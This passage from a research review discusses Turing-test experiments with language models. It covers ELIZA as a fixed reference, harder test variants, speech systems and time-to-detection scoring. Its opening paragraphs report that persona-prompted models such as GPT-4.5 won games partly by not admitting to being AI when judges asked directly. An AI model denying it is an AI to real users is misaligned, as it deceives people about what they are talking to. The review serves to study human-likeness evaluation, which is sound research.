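Developers' policies also affect the score, because developers train assistants to say that they are AI. Both prompts work against that training, and the developer decides how easily they can override it.

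In 19% of the five-minute games, judges asked directly whether a witness was human. As a rough estimate, if GPT-4.5 with its persona had told the truth whenever a judge asked, lost all of those games and won the rest at its actual rate of 73%, its overall win rate would have fallen to about 59%. Honesty alone would have caused this drop, which is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and LLaMa.

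### Judges change too

Judges' ideas of people and of AI change as they see more of what AI can do, so Jones and Bergen expect that results could change quickly. An unchanged model can therefore win more or fewer games than it did before.

Questions about human experiences worked in the 2024 experiment but had lost their value by the three-party games. Jones and Bergen found that judges who asked them in the earlier experiment were right in 75% of games, compared with about 60% for all judges. The models and the format also changed between the experiments, so the judges' ideas can't fully explain the difference.

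The 2024 judges had also begun to distrust the style that had fooled earlier judges. When they called a GPT witness an AI, their most common reasons included that it was too informal or seemed to be forcing a persona. The persona of a bored teenager who types in lower case may stop convincing people once enough of them learn that chatbots can write that way.

In a three-party test, the judge has to pick one witness as the human, so general suspicion can't lower a machine's score. But a judge with a more accurate idea of how models write will pick differently.

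The human witnesses can change as well. Brian Christian, who was a human witness in a Turing test competition, wrote that the contest to watch would be the one a year after machines first passed, when people would have to work harder to be recognisably human. If they succeeded, judges would detect an unchanged model more often.

### ELIZA as a fixed reference

To tell changes in the machines from changes in the judges, experimenters need to include a system that stays the same. ELIZA can be that system because its rules date from the 1960s and Jones and Bergen have included it in each of these experiments. If judges had become careless, ELIZA's score would have risen along with the language models' scores.

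The table shows the main scores by year and format. Two-party scores are pass rates and three-party scores are win rates, so the column for a perfect imitation gives the benchmark for each. The last column converts ELIZA's results to d', which puts both formats on one scale.

| Year and judges | Format | Perfect imitation | Language models | ELIZA | d' for ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, public players | Two-party, 5 minutes | 66% | GPT-4 49.7%; GPT-3.5 20% | 22% | 1.18 |
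| 2024, Prolific | Two-party, 5 minutes | 67% | GPT-4 54%; GPT-3.5 50% | 22% | 1.21 |
| 2025, students and Prolific | Three-party, 5 minutes | 50% | GPT-4.5 72.8%; LLaMa 56.3%; GPT-4o without a persona 21.6% | 23.3% | 1.03 |
| 2026, Prolific | Three-party, 15 minutes | 50% | GPT-5 59.3%; LLaMa 55.6% | 16.8% | 1.36 |

ELIZA's score stayed between about 17% and 23%, and its d' between 1.0 and 1.4, with differences small enough to be due to chance. Over the same experiments, the d' for the best language model fell from 0.42 to −0.86 and then rose to −0.33. Judges kept catching ELIZA while they lost the ability to catch the strong language models, so carelessness can't explain much of the change.

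ELIZA's pass rate also helps explain the odd jump in GPT-3.5's pass rate between 2023 and 2024. If the paid judges had been much easier to fool than the public players, ELIZA's rate should have risen too, but it didn't. The revised prompt or a new version of the model is therefore a more likely cause.

ELIZA is not a fully steady reference, because its score also depends on what people think an AI sounds like. As commercial assistants become smoother, ELIZA resembles them less, and judges may more often mistake it for an irritable person. Its score could then rise even if judges were paying full attention. ELIZA is also so easy to detect that a slight decline in judges' skill might not change its score.

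A second reference with a score near 50% would be more sensitive to such changes, and LLaMa is a good candidate. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, so researchers can't repeat its games with new judges. Meta has published LLaMa's parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the same model with the same persona prompt in five or ten years. If its win rate fell from 56% to 40% in otherwise identical games, either judges would have learned to recognise it or the human witnesses would have become more convincing.

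## Can a harder test still tell people and models apart?

If short games no longer separate the best models, experimenters can try to make the game harder for the machine. A new version is harder only if judges catch the same model more often than they do in the ordinary game. Few studies have checked this, because most changed the model, the prompt and the judges along with the rules.

### The same model in an easy and a hard test

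Rahimov and colleagues ran both versions with one model, Llama 3.2 1B. They recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. In the simple version, a person chatted with the model for two minutes and then said whether their partner was human. In the enhanced version, the judge had five minutes and two chat windows, one with the model and one with a real person. The judge and the human partner both had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. Each earned $0.50 for taking part and another $0.50 if the judge was right, so they had a reason to help each other.

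Without a persona prompt, judges identified the model in 28 of 41 simple games (68%) and 27 of 29 enhanced ones (93%). With a persona prompt to use typos, sarcasm and personal anecdotes, they identified it in 18 of 41 simple games (44%) and 22 of 31 enhanced ones (71%). The published test statistic for the games with the prompt, 6.21, is actually the value for the games without it. The correct value is about 5.24 (p ≈ 0.02), so the difference between simple and enhanced games is still significant.

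Some of the rise comes from the second window alone. The simple version had no human partners to provide a baseline. If its judges would have called 70% of real people human, as in the earlier two-party experiments, a detection rate of 44% gives a d' of 0.37, and judges with that sensitivity should be right in about 60% of three-party games. The observed 71% has a 95% interval from 53% to 84%, so the format could explain the whole rise. Without the persona, the same calculation gives 76%, just below the interval for the observed 93%, so the extra time, the quiz or the bonus probably helped there.

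Rahimov and colleagues conclude that a model that passes a simple test fails a more robust one. But they tested Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as LLaMa-3.1-405B, the model that won 56% of its games in Jones and Bergen's test with the same two-window, five-minute format. Other experimenters could easily add a quiz and a bonus, but this experiment can't show whether these help against a strong model.

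Rahimov and colleagues also suggest that witnesses should write software or interpret images, and that the human witness could be an expert, such as a software engineer. In the ordinary game, a model has to avoid showing expert knowledge. An expert human witness would reduce this problem, because a model that writes a working program doesn't look suspicious beside a programmer unless it works too fast, for example by finishing in ten seconds.

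### A language with less training text

Segersven and Henttonen expected Finnish to make the test harder. They recruited people through Tampere University over two weeks in May 2026, and 36 of the 66 who registered completed the experiment. Each participant judged one game while answering questions in another on the same screen. The judge sent each question to both a person and ChatGPT 5.2, and saw the two answers together. Each time, the judge guessed which was the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict.

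The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only five questions on average, so they saw about five answers from each witness. Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games typically saw four.

The study is too small to test its prediction that Finns would catch the model more often than Americans had. The Finnish judges gave 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided verdicts. If we count half of the undecided verdicts as correct, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 41% for American judges who talked to GPT-5 for 15 minutes. The difference is in the predicted direction, but its 95% interval runs from 7 points in the Americans' favour to 29 points in the Finns'. The models and prompts also differed.

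Asking the model to write the prompt may be the researchers' more useful contribution. Others can make the same request in another language or to another model, so the results depend less on a researcher's skill at writing personas.

Segersven and Henttonen made one addition, an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. This gave the model information an impostor wouldn't normally have and removed a useful clue. In the conversations Hasan and colleagues analysed, brevity was the strongest sign of a human. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge they don't know how much the instruction affected the outcome.

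They also sorted the judges' 178 interim verdicts by the reason given. The identification ratio, where 0 is chance, was −0.35 for the 58 verdicts based on language, 0.14 for the 73 based on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and 0.29 for the 24 based on what judges believed about AI's abilities and limits. The result for language is strong (p < 0.001). The benefit of looking for a self is less certain, because its p-value of 0.043 would not be significant after correcting for the comparison of five strategies.

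In one game, a judge asked what the witnesses would tell their ten-year-old selves. One witness advised worrying less about other people's opinions, and the other recommended exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge ignored the content and chose the first witness because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

Leaving out the verdicts based on language raises the overall ratio from −0.02 to about 0.14, which means judges were right 57% of the time. Warning judges that models can write colloquial Finnish might therefore help more than choosing a rarer language. But the judges who relied on language may differ from the rest in other ways, so an experimenter could test the warning by giving it to half of the judges.

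### What insiders know

People can learn language from text, which may be why it failed as a barrier. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) chose a community that shares a physical activity, rock climbing. Their model could reproduce the sport's slang and facts but was unconvincing about fear and training.

In the Finnish test, signs of bodily experience didn't help the judges. Climbers may have had an advantage because they could compare an answer about fear with their own memories of being on a rock face, whereas someone who asks a stranger about the weather can only decide whether the answer sounds plausible.

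The main difficulty is recruitment, because the judges and the human witnesses all have to be climbers. The advantage may also be temporary, since climbers write about fear too, and a newer model might imitate them better without having climbed.

French thought that even Turing's original version was too hard and too human-centred to be a reasonable test of general intelligence, and he saw no need for a stronger one. His objection applies here because, if a model fails with climbers, we learn that it lacks a climber's experience but little about its progress in mathematics or programming.

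### Imitating someone the judge knows

In the Personal Imitation Game, the machine has to pass as one particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues put a judge in a chat room with two other players, the target and a player pretending to be the target. In the all-human version, all three know one another, and the judge has ten minutes to decide which of the two is genuine. They discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid questions that would immediately reveal the answer, such as what the judge gave the target for their last birthday.

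Ten groups of three acquaintances first played without a machine. Judges picked the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%, interval 39% to 73%). People who know each other well may find it hard to recognise one another under these rules.

The researchers then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and an archive of 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024. After each message in the game, the software searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and gave them to the model, along with the author's autobiography, personality test results and a description of how he writes. The system used the model without extra training, and each call cost about four cents.

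Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues, who had known him for two to 13 years, played against this system without knowing that any player was a machine. In ten rounds, the system took the author's place while one of his friends tried to impersonate him, and judges picked the system seven times. In another 20 rounds, the system faced the author himself, and judges picked him 13 times (65%).

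Neither result differs significantly from chance. If judges really pick the author 65% of the time, a study needs about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The author also had to answer two chats at once, whereas a separate copy of the system handled each chat, so he may have seemed less like himself than usual.

The judges' comments are more encouraging for the format. The system overdid the author's style, using too many emojis and saying "Yo bruh" three times in the same pattern. One friend insulted it and became suspicious when it didn't object, because the author would have. In another game, the author mentioned a trip to New Orleans he had taken with the judge, and the system saw the remark but didn't follow up on it. A stranger would have missed most of these clues. Still, when asked directly afterwards, only six of the 20 participants said they had suspected an AI.

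Wellyanto and colleagues describe another test, the Individual Turing Test, in which current methods failed when the judges were acquaintances but did far better when they were strangers. This supports the idea that familiarity helps the judge. Their own game bans personal questions, which removes much of that advantage, but without the ban the game might end after one message.

The format is also hard to use for measuring progress over time. The archive included 2,949 other people who had never agreed to take part, and the researchers destroyed it when the study ended. Google has since retired the model, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. A later study would need a new target, who might be easier or harder to imitate.

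### Several people and machines in one chat

A group chat tests skills that most question-and-answer games leave out, such as knowing when to speak and whom to answer. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into anonymous rooms of four for three minutes. There was no set topic, and participants didn't have to take turns. Afterwards everyone, including the AI agents, had to say which of the others were human, without knowing how many were.

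People had an accuracy of 0.721 and the AI agents 0.469. The paper states that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else, which random guessing would achieve one time in eight. The other figures make more sense if they count each participant separately. Half of the participants that people labelled as human were human, and people correctly identified 66% of the humans.

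On that reading, about 28% of the participants being judged were human, and people called roughly 25% of the AI agents human. This gives a d' of about 1.1, similar to judges' sensitivity to ELIZA. The accuracy of 0.721 is less impressive than it looks because a judge who called everyone an AI would have matched it.

The machines were also easy to spot. They ran on four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and their messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, which averaged 5.3 words. Each machine sent about 3.5 times as many messages as each person and made fewer spelling mistakes. These differences appeared even though each model's prompt gave it a personality. A more effective prompt might remove most of them, so the experiment doesn't show that a group chat would expose a stronger, better-disguised model.

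Groups have one practical advantage, because a judge gives three verdicts after a single chat. But the verdicts aren't independent, since one talkative machine can dominate the conversation and leave the judge with little evidence about the other participants.

### Adding a voice

Speech systems failed most clearly. For *Human or Machine?*, 28 people recorded conversations with nine speech systems in a studio. In an online game, 397 players then listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human. The systems' pass rates ranged from 7% to 31%. Overall, players recognised about 84% of the machines and 70% of the people, a sensitivity (d') of 1.5. That is higher than judges' sensitivity to ELIZA in any of Jones and Bergen's text experiments.

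Crowd workers rated the systems close to people for logical coherence and for remembering what had been said, but lower for rhythm, stress and emotion. They also marked the systems down for agreeing, apologising and thanking too much.

The researchers also used text-to-speech programs to read conversations aloud, some adapted from real ones and some written by GPT-4o. Players judged about 36% of these recordings to be human, a higher rate than for most of the speech systems but far lower than for real people. An artificial voice therefore seems to reveal a machine even when the words come from a human conversation.

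The recordings typically lasted only 20 to 60 seconds, and players couldn't ask questions. Other choices favoured the machines. The researchers removed conversations in which a system admitted to being an AI, evened out the pauses between speakers, and left out many human conversations with interruptions because the systems couldn't imitate them. A live conversation might have exposed the systems even more easily.

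Players most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Jones and Bergen found no such consistent link in their three-party text games. If experience does help people recognise artificial speech, a speech test with practised listeners could stay useful after ordinary listeners start to fail.

It is less clear that such a test would track general ability. *Human or Machine?* reports almost no correlation (0.05) between pass rates and scores on a test of reasoning about audio. But the comparison covers only four systems, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The recordings date from 2025 or earlier, so the results also provide little evidence about newer voices.

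*The conversational action test* (Albert, Housley and colleagues, 2025) compares what speakers do in telephone service calls involving an AI agent with what they do in similar calls between people, without asking anyone to guess who is human. This could reveal differences that callers don't notice, but analysts have to study the calls in detail.

The table shows the judges' results on the d' scale. It omits the climbing test because that test's main finding is about what the model could discuss.

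| Test | Machine | Judges' results | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Machine?* | Nine speech systems | Called 16% of machines and 70% of people human | 1.5 |
| Di Maio and colleagues | Four small open models | Called about 25% of machines and 66% of people human | 1.1 |
| Rahimov and colleagues, enhanced test | Llama 3.2 1B with a persona | Right in 71% of 31 games | 0.8 |
| Wellyanto and colleagues, against the author | Gemini 1.5 Pro with his messages | Right in 65% of 20 rounds | 0.5 |
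| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | Right in 51% of 36 games | 0.05 |

Among the text tests, judges did best against the small models and worst against ChatGPT 5.2, as we would expect if the model's strength mattered more than the added difficulty of the test. Four tests with such different rules can't establish this, but they give little reason to think that a new rule alone restores judges' ability to detect a strong model.

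### Two hours with a determined judge

Some proposals give the judge far more time. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, each of three judges questions the machine and three people in separate two-hour text interviews, for a total of 24 hours. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of two of the people.

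The interviews are demanding, but three judges provide little protection against a lucky pass. If each judge has an 80% chance of catching the machine, it will still convince at least two of them about one time in ten. Over ten independent trials, it would have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. The ranking rule makes a lucky pass less likely, but adding judges would be a better safeguard.

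The forecasting website Metaculus also uses a two-hour test in one of its questions about when general AI will arrive. Participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour people and expose the machine. One well-designed demonstration is enough to pass the test, but to count as general AI, a system must also meet three other conditions: assembling a model car, answering exam questions and solving programming problems.

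None of the experiments described so far meets either standard. Some Finnish games lasted nearly two hours but included only a handful of questions. Judges nearly always identified GPT-4-Turbo in the untimed test, but it is an older model.

Longer games greatly increase the time needed to run the test. It takes about 195 games to distinguish judges who are right 60% of the time from judges who are guessing, which means 16 hours of play with five-minute games but 390 hours with two-hour games.

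No test length is obviously the right one. *The Turing Test (draft)* describes a hypothetical machine that remains a convincing pen-pal for a lifetime, and argues that it would be arbitrary to decide that nobody had understood the letters just because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. *The flawed Turing test* predicts that the first machines to pass will be built for that purpose, and says that how much a pass means depends on the test's length and complexity.

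### Measuring the time until detection

Experimenters could measure how long a model lasts before judges identify it, instead of choosing a fixed test length. The score might be the time by which half of the judges have correctly identified the model. A model that lasted an hour would score better than one that lasted ten minutes, even if both pass a five-minute test. Statisticians already have methods for handling games that end before the judge identifies the model, because medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

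A simple model shows why this scale could keep working for longer than a pass rate. Suppose that every exchange gives the judge a separate piece of evidence with a sensitivity of d₁. After n exchanges, the judge's total sensitivity is d₁√n, and the number needed to be right in 75% of three-party games is

n ≈ 0.91 / d₁²

The judge needs about 10 exchanges when d₁ is 0.3 and about 91 when it is 0.1. Each time a better model halves the evidence in an exchange, the required number quadruples, so small improvements that barely change the result of a short game would make a large difference to how long the judge needs.

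Jones and Bergen's results for ELIZA fit this model well. Prolific judges identified ELIZA in 73% of games with about eight messages. The model predicts 84% for games with 22 messages, and judges achieved 83%. The results for LLaMa don't fit. Judges identified it in only 35% of the short games, and the model predicts that more of the same misleading evidence would lower this to about 27%, but it rose to 44%. Later messages may have corrected some first impressions, although the two experiments used different people.

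LLaMa also shows the main weakness of the scale. If most judges still choose the machine as the human when the game ends, the time half of them would need to identify it is unknown, and half may never do so. Guessing distorts the scale too, because a lucky guess after ten seconds looks like a very fast detection. Experimenters would need to subtract the rate at which judges mistake real people for machines, and find judges who can eventually identify the model.

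X-Turing, a method Wu, Wu and Zhao proposed in 2025, comes close to such a measurement by reporting pass rates after different numbers of turns. GPT-4's pass rate was 51.9% after three turns and 38.9% after ten. To save time, the researchers used software to generate most of the longer conversations, so these figures don't show how long GPT-4 would last with a person who questioned it throughout.

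The Finnish experiment also recorded 178 interim verdicts, of which 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. The final verdicts were hardly better. This gives no sign that judges got better at identifying the machine as the game went on, but they may not have made much use of the earlier answers. Only nine interim verdicts relied on consistency with what a witness had said before, the kind of evidence a longer game should provide.

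Wellyanto and colleagues let judges stop early, but the judges used the full ten minutes in 28 of the 30 all-human rounds. When a judge stops is therefore a poor measure of when they made up their mind. Segersven and Henttonen asked for a verdict and a confidence rating after every question, which gives more information. Their software is free to use, so other researchers could run games of 20 or 30 questions with ELIZA, LLaMa and a current model, and measure how many questions judges need to do better than chance against each.
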